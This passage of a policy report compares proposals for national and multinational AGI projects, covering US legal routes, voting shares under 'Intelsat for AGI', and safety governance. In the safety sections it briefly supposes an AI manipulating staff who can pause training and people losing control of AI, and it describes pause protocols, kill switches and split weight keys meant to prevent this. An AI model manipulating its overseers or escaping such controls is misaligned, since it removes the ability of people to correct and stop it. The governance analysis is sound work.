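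Governments could fairly easily enforce a ban against their own large companies, because only a handful can afford the large training runs involved and their employees could report violations. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests testing models at intervals during training and placing the project's supervisors inside companies. Offenders could lose the right to train models or go to prison.

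Countries outside the project are a bigger difficulty. Under Forethought's plan, those that gave up frontier training would receive cheap access to AI and a share of the profits, while the rest would lose all AI-related trade with members. This might persuade a country with no frontier developer, but China would have to give up its own developers and depend on a project in which the United States held most of the votes. If China refused, the ban would end the race between Western companies but not the one between the United States and China.

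Forethought's note on differential development proposes a narrower ban, covering only large training runs meant to automate AI research or to produce catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build advanced AI for medicine or forecasting, so they would have less reason to resist the ban, and other countries would have less reason to race. But someone might fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. The ban would also have to distinguish automated AI research from ordinary programming help, as Casar's would. Forethought compares this problem with financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law describes every form of it. The comparison fits a company that secretly sets out to automate its research better than one that just keeps improving its programming assistant.

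Strictly enforced licensing can resemble a single project. A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's note argued that if one authority decides who may train which models, and when, AI development is already centralised. Davidson replied that there is an important difference, because under licensing no single project would have sole control of the technology. That difference matters most if the main fear is abuse of power. If the main fear is that any frontier developer might lose control of its AI, the licensing authority's decisions matter more than the number of licence holders.

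### Civilian or military?

Brundage wants a civilian project but calls military use "one of the hardest parts" of the idea. A civilian project could work more openly with foreign scientists and would probably frighten other countries less. It would also suit the technology's likely uses, which Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) predicts will be mainly commercial.

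One objection is that no government would pay for the world's most capable AI and then forbid its own armed forces to use it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this, because a government that rejects a supplier's limits is unlikely to accept much stricter ones from a project unless its rivals accept them too.

Civilian and military abilities are also hard to separate. A model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can help an attacker find the same flaws. The project could decide who used the model, but it couldn't restrict the ability itself to civilian uses.

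If armed forces could not use the project's models, they would want to train their own. Allowing this would create a second frontier developer, and probably a more secretive one. Brundage considers two responses but commits to neither. Countries could allow weaker military AI, negotiate limits on it, for example on autonomous weapons, and use the project's technology to help detect violations. Or the project could develop defensive military systems and share them widely, so that no country gained an advantage in attack. The second option requires separating defence from attack, which may be no easier than separating civilian from military use.

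A more practical boundary might lie between building a general model and adapting it for war. The project would supply tested models to armed forces, which would add their own secret data and equipment elsewhere. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues, in reply to Aschenbrenner, that if AI is an ingredient in thousands of products, governments can keep the military ones secret without controlling the whole industry. Leaving military adaptation to the armed forces would keep generals out of the project's management and avoid creating a second frontier developer. It would do little to reassure China, though, and scientists who had joined a civilian project might object to supplying armed forces at all.

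### What no version of the project settles

None of these projects would stop people misusing weaker models, including those that anyone can download. Brundage's project would cover only the most capable systems. He thinks it could stay ahead of outsiders, but accepts that some abilities, such as designing biological weapons, may be dangerous however far ahead it is. As methods improve, more people will be able to afford a model with such an ability. The project's own models could help develop vaccines and repair software, but hospitals, companies and governments would still have to put those defences in place.

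A project would not prevent job losses either. The narrow design might speed them up, because several companies would have strong models and good reason to sell them quickly. A full project could delay a release or share its profits, but Forethought's plan gives those profits to investors and countries and sets nothing aside for people who lose their jobs. National governments would still be responsible for unemployment benefits, retraining and taxes.

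Ordinary regulation would also have to continue, because somebody must decide who pays when an AI agent damages a stranger's property, or whether an employer may let AI choose its staff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government testers inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

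A government that created a project would still need a regulator of this kind. Companies could make the project's models dangerous while adapting them, and without an outside regulator the project would be the only judge of whether its own models were safe.

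## How would a project run by one government work?

A national project needs the consent of only one government, so it would probably be quicker to set up than one shared by several countries. The United States is the natural example, because American companies own most of the leading AI developers. Its government could buy the work by contract, form a partnership with the companies, use its own laboratories, or take over companies. It has clear legal authority to buy the work by contract, but much less to compel companies.

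### Four routes

| Route | Who employs the researchers | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with existing companies | The companies | Ordinary purchasing law and money from Congress | A company can refuse or set conditions |
| Public-private partnership | The companies | A negotiated agreement, perhaps backed by a new law | Antitrust law, if competitors pool their work |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The contractor | The Energy Department's existing powers and money from Congress | The laboratory has to acquire the companies' know-how |
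| Nationalisation | The government | An act of Congress | The owners must receive compensation |

The simplest route is for the government to contract with one or more companies to train models to its specification. Agencies can avoid many of the usual purchasing rules by using a flexible agreement called an "other transaction". But suppliers can insist on limits, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

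A partnership would let the companies pool chips and methods, which competitors normally can't do without antitrust risk. The Defense Production Act partly solves this by letting the government set up voluntary agreements with industry. Companies that act under such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, but the agreement has to serve national defence and officials have to supervise it.

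Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. The government owns the site and the equipment, while a university or company hires the staff and manages the work. A laboratory like this would suit a project that needed strict security. The laboratory would still have to hire people who know how to train frontier models, or license the methods from a company.

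### What the Defense Production Act can compel

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms within days. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argued that whether this use of the Act would be legal depended on exactly what the government demanded.

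The government can require a company to serve it before other customers, and regularly does so in defence purchasing. Its claim to use Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits is weaker. The government could argue that Claude without those limits is the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording may favour the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and forcing a company to make one might also violate its freedom of speech.

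A national project would go further and require companies to do years of research towards a model that nobody has built. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, doubts that the Act clearly covers products a company doesn't ordinarily supply. The government could answer that training frontier models is what these companies ordinarily do, and no court has settled the question.

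To give a project all the chips, the government would rely on its power under the Defense Production Act to allocate materials and services, which presidents have barely used since the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market.

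Other parts of the Act provide money, but not on the scale of a frontier project. The Act's fund can carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next, enough for two to four training runs of 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's cost estimates. Spending more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies to fix any one shortage requires an act of Congress.

A long project could not safely depend on the Act, because it keeps expiring. It lapsed in 1990–91 and again in late 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

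A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow compulsory orders only in a declared emergency or disaster. This limit might not restrain a determined president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

Even so, the threat of an order can be enough to make a company comply. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if he could frighten the company into agreeing.

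### Taking a company over

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law authorised the seizure, and the Court held that the president could not create that authority himself, even in wartime. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with the approval of Congress and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

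At that time the Defense Production Act still gave the president power to requisition property, but Truman had not used it. Congress let that power expire the following year, so a president who wanted to seize an AI company today would probably need a new law.

The Constitution also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually award the market value, which is hard to establish for a company whose worth depends on whether it will build AGI. Suppose three developers were worth $500 billion each. Buying them would cost $1.5 trillion, about six times the yearly budget of Epoch AI's Apollo-sized project, not counting any new chips. The government might still owe compensation if it only copied a company's weights, since the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property.

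Congress has authorised large takeovers before. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law. Congress then based the owners' compensation on their average income over three earlier years, and the government returned the railways in 1920. Under that formula, an AI company that had lost money for three years would receive nothing, and its investors would sue.

### Aschenbrenner's partnership and the Genesis Mission

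In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagined companies "voluntarily" joining a national effort, perhaps through a joint venture of AI developers, cloud companies and the government. He did not expect the government to seize the companies. The Pentagon would instead deal with them much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028.

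Most of the legal obstacles disappear if the companies really agree. But Aschenbrenner's own quotation marks suggest that he expected some pressure. A company that agreed only because it feared seizure might be a poor partner, especially if its researchers were free to leave.

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI programme. In an executive order of 24 November 2025, President Trump told the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that would link the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories. The department would use it to train models for particular sciences and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run experiments. The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270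 days to show the platform working on at least one.

This project develops models as tools for science, not AGI. The companies remain responsible for the most capable general models, and the order does not stop anyone from training one. A government that later wanted an AGI project could build on this project's secure computers and agreements with companies, but it would still need far more chips, a different mandate from Congress, and safety rules for much more dangerous work.

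### What Hastings-Woodhouse would build into a project

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts to propose such rules for a project under direct US control. The paper mentions four priorities but lists only three. The project should keep estimating how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, remain able to give up the goal of building AGI quickly, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. Seven safety features are meant to serve these priorities. The last column of the table covers the case of a government that has decided to continue whatever the evidence shows.

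| Feature | Purpose | Its value if the government will not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Leaders hear about dangerous abilities quickly | They know about the danger but carry on |
| Pause protocols | Staff and leaders can halt training | Only short pauses happen |
| A board with binding powers | Experts decide whether the work may continue | Lost, if the government ignores or replaces the board |
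| Audits and risk estimates | Independent staff look for failures and estimate the danger | The project can still fix smaller faults |
| Verification research | Countries can check one another's compliance with a treaty | Small, unless another government uses it |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | The government judges rivals accurately and prepares for emergencies | Mostly kept, except for the plan for a pause |
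| A plan for automated research | People limit how much AI does and how fast | AI can still help with safety research, but the limits fail |

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list, and whenever effective computing power (which also counts improvements in methods) grew by a fixed factor. In 2025 that factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. A hundredfold increase would trigger six reports under OpenAI's rule but two under Google DeepMind's.

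Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's leaders at the same time, as in CRITIC, the US system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Employees could also dispute a decision anonymously by having a representative take it to a panel of experts outside their chain of command.

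Any technical employee could pause a training run by telling one designated person, who would have no contact with the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and eventually from the board. The president could also order a halt.

An employee might stop the run to sabotage the project, but short pauses would cause little delay. If each of 1,000 employees wrongly stopped the run for an hour once every five years, the project would lose about 200 hours a year, or 2% of its time, plus the time needed to restart. The greater danger is that managers would learn to ignore the alarms.

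Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to block work it considered unsafe, but not to decide how the government used the AI. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before and after pre-training, before using a model internally, and before giving it more access to data or systems. At each point, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below an agreed limit. American regulators already ask nuclear reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

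Choosing the board would be contentious. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, which found that most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk and that those who knew them tended to be more worried. A president could therefore influence the board's decisions by choosing which kind of expert to nominate.

A special inspector general with AI expertise could audit the project, checking whether it followed its own rules and looking for weaknesses in those rules. The inspector general would be separate from the team that estimates the chance of catastrophe.

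A national laboratory outside the secret core of the project would develop ways to verify compliance with a treaty, including monitoring features in chips. The laboratory could cooperate with other countries because its work would reveal little about the project's models.

An office independent of the developers would track China's progress, because the developers might exaggerate it to justify going faster. The office would also plan for crises such as the theft of model weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup. If the project paused because of a serious danger, the office's plan would be to tell China why, offer evidence and seek a treaty.

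The board would limit how much authority AI systems had and how far they could speed up research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. A speed limit would reduce the project's lead, so a government in a race would be tempted to raise the limit.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government that sincerely adopted the safeguards would have to expect delays, possibly long ones. A government that had promised to beat China would find those delays hard to accept, so Congress would do better to include the power to pause in the law that creates the project.

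### Would the best researchers join?

A project could fail because the people it needed refused to work for it. The Defense Production Act doesn't let the government make them stay, because it excludes contracts of employment from priority orders. Federal salaries are far below what leading AI companies pay, and secret work usually requires American citizenship, which would rule out many of the industry's foreign staff. Some researchers would also object to military uses.

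A project that worked through companies or contractors could avoid federal pay scales when hiring researchers, and it might attract them by offering more computing power than any one company has. The government could also speed up citizenship or security checks for the researchers it most needed. These measures would not help with researchers who disagreed with the project's aims, though a voluntary partnership would probably lose fewer of them than nationalisation would.

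As AI does more of the research, a project may need fewer people to make progress. It would still need experts to judge the AI's work, so losing experienced safety researchers could be more damaging than losing as many programmers.

### Would government be too slow?

Public purchasing is slow, and Congress often fails to pass a full budget on time. The stopgap law that Trump signed in September funds "continuing projects and activities", and agencies generally can't start new programmes under such laws. A frontier developer that had to wait months for approval to buy chips would quickly fall behind.

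The United States has moved faster when its leaders cared enough, as in the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed. Other transaction agreements and priority orders can save time. Congress could also approve several years of funding at once, though it would then have less control over the project each year.

Slowness could have some benefits. Barnett and Scher list bureaucracy, civilian advisers and public input among the things that might make a national project less likely to race. But only some delays make a project safer. Time spent testing a model may reveal dangers that time spent waiting for purchasing approval probably wouldn't.

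### Would secrecy shut out safety researchers?

Academics and nonprofit groups now find many faults in AI models and publish their results. A secret project would exclude most of them, and those it hired might not be free to publish. If the whole staff depended on the project for their clearances and careers, a mistaken belief about safety could go unchallenged for a long time.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from organisations independent of the AI companies, such as METR and Redwood Research. The Pentagon's inspector general might also cover the project, and would then send Congress a report twice a year, with a public version that left out secrets. Employees who speak up would also need stronger legal protection. Existing law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger could be hard to prove before a disaster.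 Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

The government could also keep weights and training methods secret while publishing most safety research. But some safety findings reveal how a model works or how to misuse it. Outside reviewers with security clearances could examine those findings, but a few dozen reviewers would not replace an open research community.

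### The case that a national project is too dangerous

Barnett and Scher consider a more aggressive project than the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes. In their scenario, the government races to build AI far more capable than human experts, perhaps to gain a decisive military advantage and use it to control AI development everywhere. They list seven ways for it to fail:

- China overtakes the United States.
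- Terrorists or hostile states obtain dangerous AI.
- The project provokes a war.
- Progress stalls because of limits in hardware or methods.
- People lose control of the AI.
- The AI doesn't provide a decisive advantage, for example because other countries can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
- The project's leaders seize power, or nobody can agree on how to use the AI.

The project has to avoid all seven failures to achieve its aims. If, for illustration, each had an independent 10% chance of happening, the project would succeed only about 48% of the time. Some failures, such as a stall in progress, would not be catastrophes. The risks also affect one another. Moving faster makes it less likely that China will overtake the project but leaves less time to notice that the AI is unsafe. Barnett and Scher argue that a racing project will tend to solve only the easiest safety problems,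 because the harder ones take time to find and solve.

But a national project need not race or seek military dominance. One that followed Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would avoid some of these dangers, though China might not believe the project's aims were limited. Barnett and Scher themselves suggest that aiming for a specific capability could be safer than building superintelligence first and deciding later what to do with it.

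Supporters can also say that companies are already racing, and that a single project would be easier to stop. Barnett and Scher partly agree, noting that a halt might be simpler to coordinate with fewer developers, and that the project could switch to building the technology needed to enforce one. But the people in charge would then have to give up the power they had just gained. They might also be the last to accept that their strategy had failed, so they should not make the decision to switch alone.

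Barnett and Scher disagree with Hastings-Woodhouse less than it seems, since they all want the government to be able to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to build that ability into a project, while Barnett and Scher want countries to build that ability first and doubt that a project created for a race would ever use it. Their doubt is reasonable, and even a project that did stop would need some way to get China to stop as well.

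### How China steers its companies

China has many ways to steer its AI companies without taking them over. The Cairo Review lists Communist Party channels, data rules, cybersecurity reviews and model registration. The government is also encouraging state-owned companies to build more computing capacity, which lets officials influence who gets chips without managing the laboratories. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirmed that private companies have an important place in the economy.

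A takeover could drive away researchers and weaken the competition between companies and the open research on which Chinese AI depends. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted instructions, a serious safety incident or a crisis over Taiwan occurred, or the United States crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, the state would probably begin with tighter licences, guaranteed government access and direct instructions.

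Chinese officials may gradually control companies so tightly that the companies stop innovating, while the American government may do too little until a crisis and then improvise, as it did with its export controls in June. China's example weakens the argument that the United States must nationalise its companies to keep up with China. If an American project alarmed Beijing, China could direct more chips and state contracts to its best developers within weeks, without first merging them.

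## How would a project shared by several countries work?

The most detailed design for a project shared by several countries is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill published in January 2026. Its main idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that countries other than the United States need real influence over only a few decisions. Leaving the rest to the United States should make the plan easier to agree on and less bureaucratic.

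### What was Intelsat?

Intelsat was an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. In 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements founding Intelsat. Members contributed capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

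The United States could have built Intelsat's network alone. It had a large technical lead, and COMSAT easily raised $200 million from investors. But according to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the government wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed other countries to build or accept ground stations. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise create a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, realised that they lacked the technology, and bargained as a group instead.

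Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system, which the members first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead with the support of those three countries alone. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

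The Americans got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, and COMSAT stopped managing the system in 1979. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition had grown and the Cold War had ended.

Intelsat is a useful precedent because the United States had a commanding lead but still accepted limits on its power, within two years of passing the law that created COMSAT. But the armed forces had separate satellites, so sharing the civilian ones gave away few military secrets. A shared AGI would be much more sensitive. The promise to renegotiate was also more valuable in the 1960s, when everyone expected the American lead to shrink. MacAskill's draft treaty contains a similar promise, but a project that built superintelligence might make the United States so powerful that its partners would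 have nothing to bargain with.

### How would "Intelsat for AGI" work?

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because they are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries could become members later, and companies could buy shares.

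MacAskill omits Taiwan from the list of founders, despite its chip factories, to leave room for China to join. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests that Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. Taiwan might get its shares at a reduced price in return for providing the factories.

The project would own the models its contractors built. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the project once it had AGI.

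If any one government could use the switches alone, one that was hacked or blackmailed could stop the whole project. MacAskill also admits that the United States might refuse. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, the allies could destroy half of the computing power, but the United States would still have the other half if it broke the agreement.

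The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them between the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed. Forethought suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which can divide the key to the encrypted weights. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The project draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 3*x* + 7, and gives each country a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. For six countries out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

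This protects stored weights better than weights in use, because chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it. A government that controlled the building might be able to copy the weights while the model is running.

Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they did not attack members or train frontier models without permission. Together, these countries would receive 10% of the project's shares, half divided equally between them and half according to population. Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion and 180 countries with eight billion people qualified. A country of 10 million people would receive about $340 million, or $34 per person, while a country of 1.4 billion would receive about $9 billion, or about $6 per person. Members would also promise to respect these countries' sovereignty, which might matter more to them than the money.

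### Who could outvote whom?

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, leaving 23% for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could win any decision that needed a simple majority.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. They include choosing the developer, limiting the goals the AI may have, releasing models or their weights, and amending the treaty. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need 14.7 percentage points from others to reach two-thirds. The eight other founders have 15 points, so the nine could narrowly pass a decision without anybody else. Nothing could pass without the United States, because all the others together hold only 48%.

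Requiring six founders to approve major decisions gives the smaller allies much more power than their shares do. Any four founders could block a decision, even though four average allies would hold only 7.5% of the shares.

However, Forethought's draft treaty omits this requirement and calls only for two-thirds of the votes. It also gives no votes to shares owned by companies, which increases the weight of the other shares. If companies own *v* per cent of the shares, the United States has 52/(100 − *v*) of the votes, which reaches two-thirds when *v* is 22. The table shows the results under the draft treaty.

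| Shares that carry votes | American part of the vote | Extra points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except half of those for sale | 58.8% | 7 |
| All except those for sale | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | None |

The United States would probably have two-thirds of the votes from the start, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. It would lose that majority once other countries had bought slightly more than one percentage point. But the draft lists influence as a benefit of membership, so the 10% reserved for countries in good standing may carry no votes either. In that case, other countries would have to buy more than 11 percentage points. Until they had bought enough, the United States could choose the AI's goals, release its weights and rewrite the treaty without any other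 country's agreement.

This is probably a drafting mistake, since MacAskill says he wants meaningful constraints on American power. Intelsat avoided the problem by requiring 12.5% of the vote from other members in addition to the American votes, however large the American share became. An AI treaty could copy that rule or write the founders' veto into its text.

The list of major decisions does not mention starting a larger training run. A policy on when development may safely continue would need two-thirds of the votes, and that policy could cover training. If it did not, the United States could decide alone when to build a more capable model. It might also be able to decide alone how much to use the model for AI research inside the project, depending on whether that use counted as "deploying" the model.

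### Three other designs

Other designs differ most in how they treat China and existing developers.

| Design | Who decides | China | Existing frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Members vote by shares, with an American majority | May join later | Need permission for the largest training runs |
| Brundage's "CERN for AI" | Undecided, with wider approval for riskier steps | Should join fairly early | Gradually pool their work |
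| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States, after consulting allies | Stays out | Join, or lose priority for the newest chips |
| MAGIC | Left open | Could help to lead it | Must stop advanced development everywhere |

Brundage summarises the stages of his plan as "5-4-5", meaning level 5 security on RAND's scale, then level 4 safety (the highest on the scale he uses), then AI with level 5 capabilities. He expects such AI to outperform any human organisation at well-defined computer work. During the safety stage, companies would test one another's models and agree on a common policy for developing more powerful ones. The public would help decide how much risk is acceptable.

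Brundage would start with small contributions. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3%. Governments and companies could also sign promises that take effect only when enough others have signed. Both methods reduce the risk of being the only one to give something up. They work better for chips than for knowledge, because a company can withdraw its chips but can't take back a training method its partners have learned.

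Brundage leaves the voting rules open but warns that a country with a secret AI programme could use its vote to slow the shared project down while its own programme caught up. He suggests that randomly chosen people, with no stake in any country's programme, might make some of the decisions.

The allied partnership Belfield describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would give the allies less formal power. It is modelled on the American-led F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that pay more get earlier access and more of the technology. Belfield expects the United States to consult its allies and then decide. The allies could object, or leave and take their money and chip-making equipment with them. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security.

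Belfield would have chipmakers sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, which would pass them on to licensed organisations after using them. The plan would not ban private frontier training, but companies that wanted to work at the frontier would have to join the project. The system would be simple to run because few companies make the chips. But it would fail if developers found ways to train frontier models on older chips, of which they already have millions.

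The most far-reaching plan is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable ones; otherwise, it would stop and wait for better methods. Its first products would be scientific advances such as new medicines, which all member countries would share.

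The ban on everyone else would cover training runs above about 10^24 operations. GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, so the ban would have covered the leading models of 2023. At the rental prices in Epoch AI's estimate, a run at the limit costs only about $2–4 million, so inspectors would have to watch thousands of companies and universities as well as a few very large companies. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect the limit would have to fall as methods improve, which would add still more organizations to watch.

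*Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a similar worldwide cap. Neither the United States nor China has shown any sign of accepting such a complete monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues don't assess political feasibility, but they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and later turn them into a treaty.

### Why would the United States share a project?

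Countries might share a project to save money, but the saving would be fairly small. If the project had Epoch AI's Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year, and the shareholders covered the 10% reserved for other countries in proportion to their own shares, the United States would pay about $141 billion. It would save about $103 billion, which is less than half of what Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026. MacAskill expected the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would make sharing the cost more attractive. Going by Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's recent models, such an expensive run may not be necessary.

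Access to chips and people is a better reason for sharing the project. An agreement could give the project priority for advanced chips, which are made with Dutch machines. Some researchers, both foreign and American, might also be more willing to work for several democracies than for one government.

The allies could use threats as well as offers. MacAskill suggests that they could withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI, or build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that ended American dominance in large passenger jets. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle-sized power can match the United States or China on its own, but that such powers can keep some technological independence by working together.

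It is doubtful whether they would carry out such threats. Belfield points out that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China. According to a Forethought note on middle powers, it is hard to see what Britain could do if the United States denied it access. The economist Cristina Caffarra attacked the whole idea in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (October 2026), warning that tying European industry to American AI companies would make Europe more dependent on them.

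In June, American export controls cut off institutions in fifteen partner countries just after Anthropic had extended Mythos to them, which showed the allies how easily they could lose access without a treaty. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, recommends that countries secure a place in the supply chain that America cannot easily do without. This would help most if AI advanced quickly and the best models stayed far ahead of cheap ones, but Washington would then also have the most reason to keep the best models to itself.

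The allies could lose this leverage once the United States had enough chips to build AGI alone, so they would do best to bargain early and together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. MacAskill likewise recommends that a small group of democracies agree among themselves before they approach the United States. He thinks the United States would be far more likely to accept if its leaders expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, but he thinks they probably won't expect this.

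### Could China join?

Under MacAskill's plan, China could become a member but not a founder. It would have to stop unapproved frontier training, and in return it could buy the advanced chips that American export controls now deny it. Even if it bought all 23% of the shares for sale, the nine founders together could still outvote it on major decisions, at worst by 67% to 33%. China would need only one founder's support to block a major decision, but it could not stop the United States from winning ordinary votes. It seems unlikely to give up its own developers on these terms.

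Belfield would keep China out because of the risk of spying, and reassure it in other ways. Several governments would have to know about each large training run, so it would be hard for the project to prepare a surprise attack in secret. The project could also tell China when runs were due and share edited versions of the safety results. Brundage thinks the question of Chinese membership cannot be put off for long, because China is strong in AI and Taiwan is important to chip-making. He hopes a secure project that is open about most of its work could eventually include both countries.

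Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China leading the effort together, perhaps from a neutral site such as Singapore. The two countries are far from this kind of cooperation. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed on nothing significant, according to The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

An alliance without China could also make China more afraid. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* observes that other countries might force a single leading country to share its AI by threatening war or cutting off chip supplies. A consortium would be harder to force because it would be stronger, would have fewer opponents and could include the whole chip supply chain. That would make its members safer but give China less reason to wait and see what they did with their lead.

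### Would it be too slow or too leaky?

A project with more members requires more negotiation. Intelsat's founders signed their interim agreements quickly, but the permanent ones took from 1969 to 1973. The F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns, as Belfield acknowledges. MacAskill's plan would avoid much of this delay by letting the United States make routine decisions alone, so its allies could delay only the major ones.

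A deadline like Intelsat's 60-day rule could prevent deadlock over budgets and contracts. It would be a poor way to decide whether to release a dangerous model, because members who wanted more tests would lose their veto by waiting for the results. It is safer to keep the model unreleased until enough members agree, even if the project loses some of its lead.

Leaks are harder to prevent when several countries share a project. A reader of Forethought's Intelsat history objected that a multinational project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. But several of the other spies were American, so a purely national project would not have been safe either.

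Brundage suggests dividing knowledge of the project's methods among its staff so that no single person could leak all of them. This would slow researchers down, and outsiders might find it harder to trust a project whose own staff knew only parts of it. But a country can vote on releasing a model without knowing how to train it, as long as it has reliable test results and its own experts to check them. Hausenloy and colleagues would similarly have many countries take part in the ban but only a carefully chosen group do the most sensitive research.

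### Does American control defeat the purpose?

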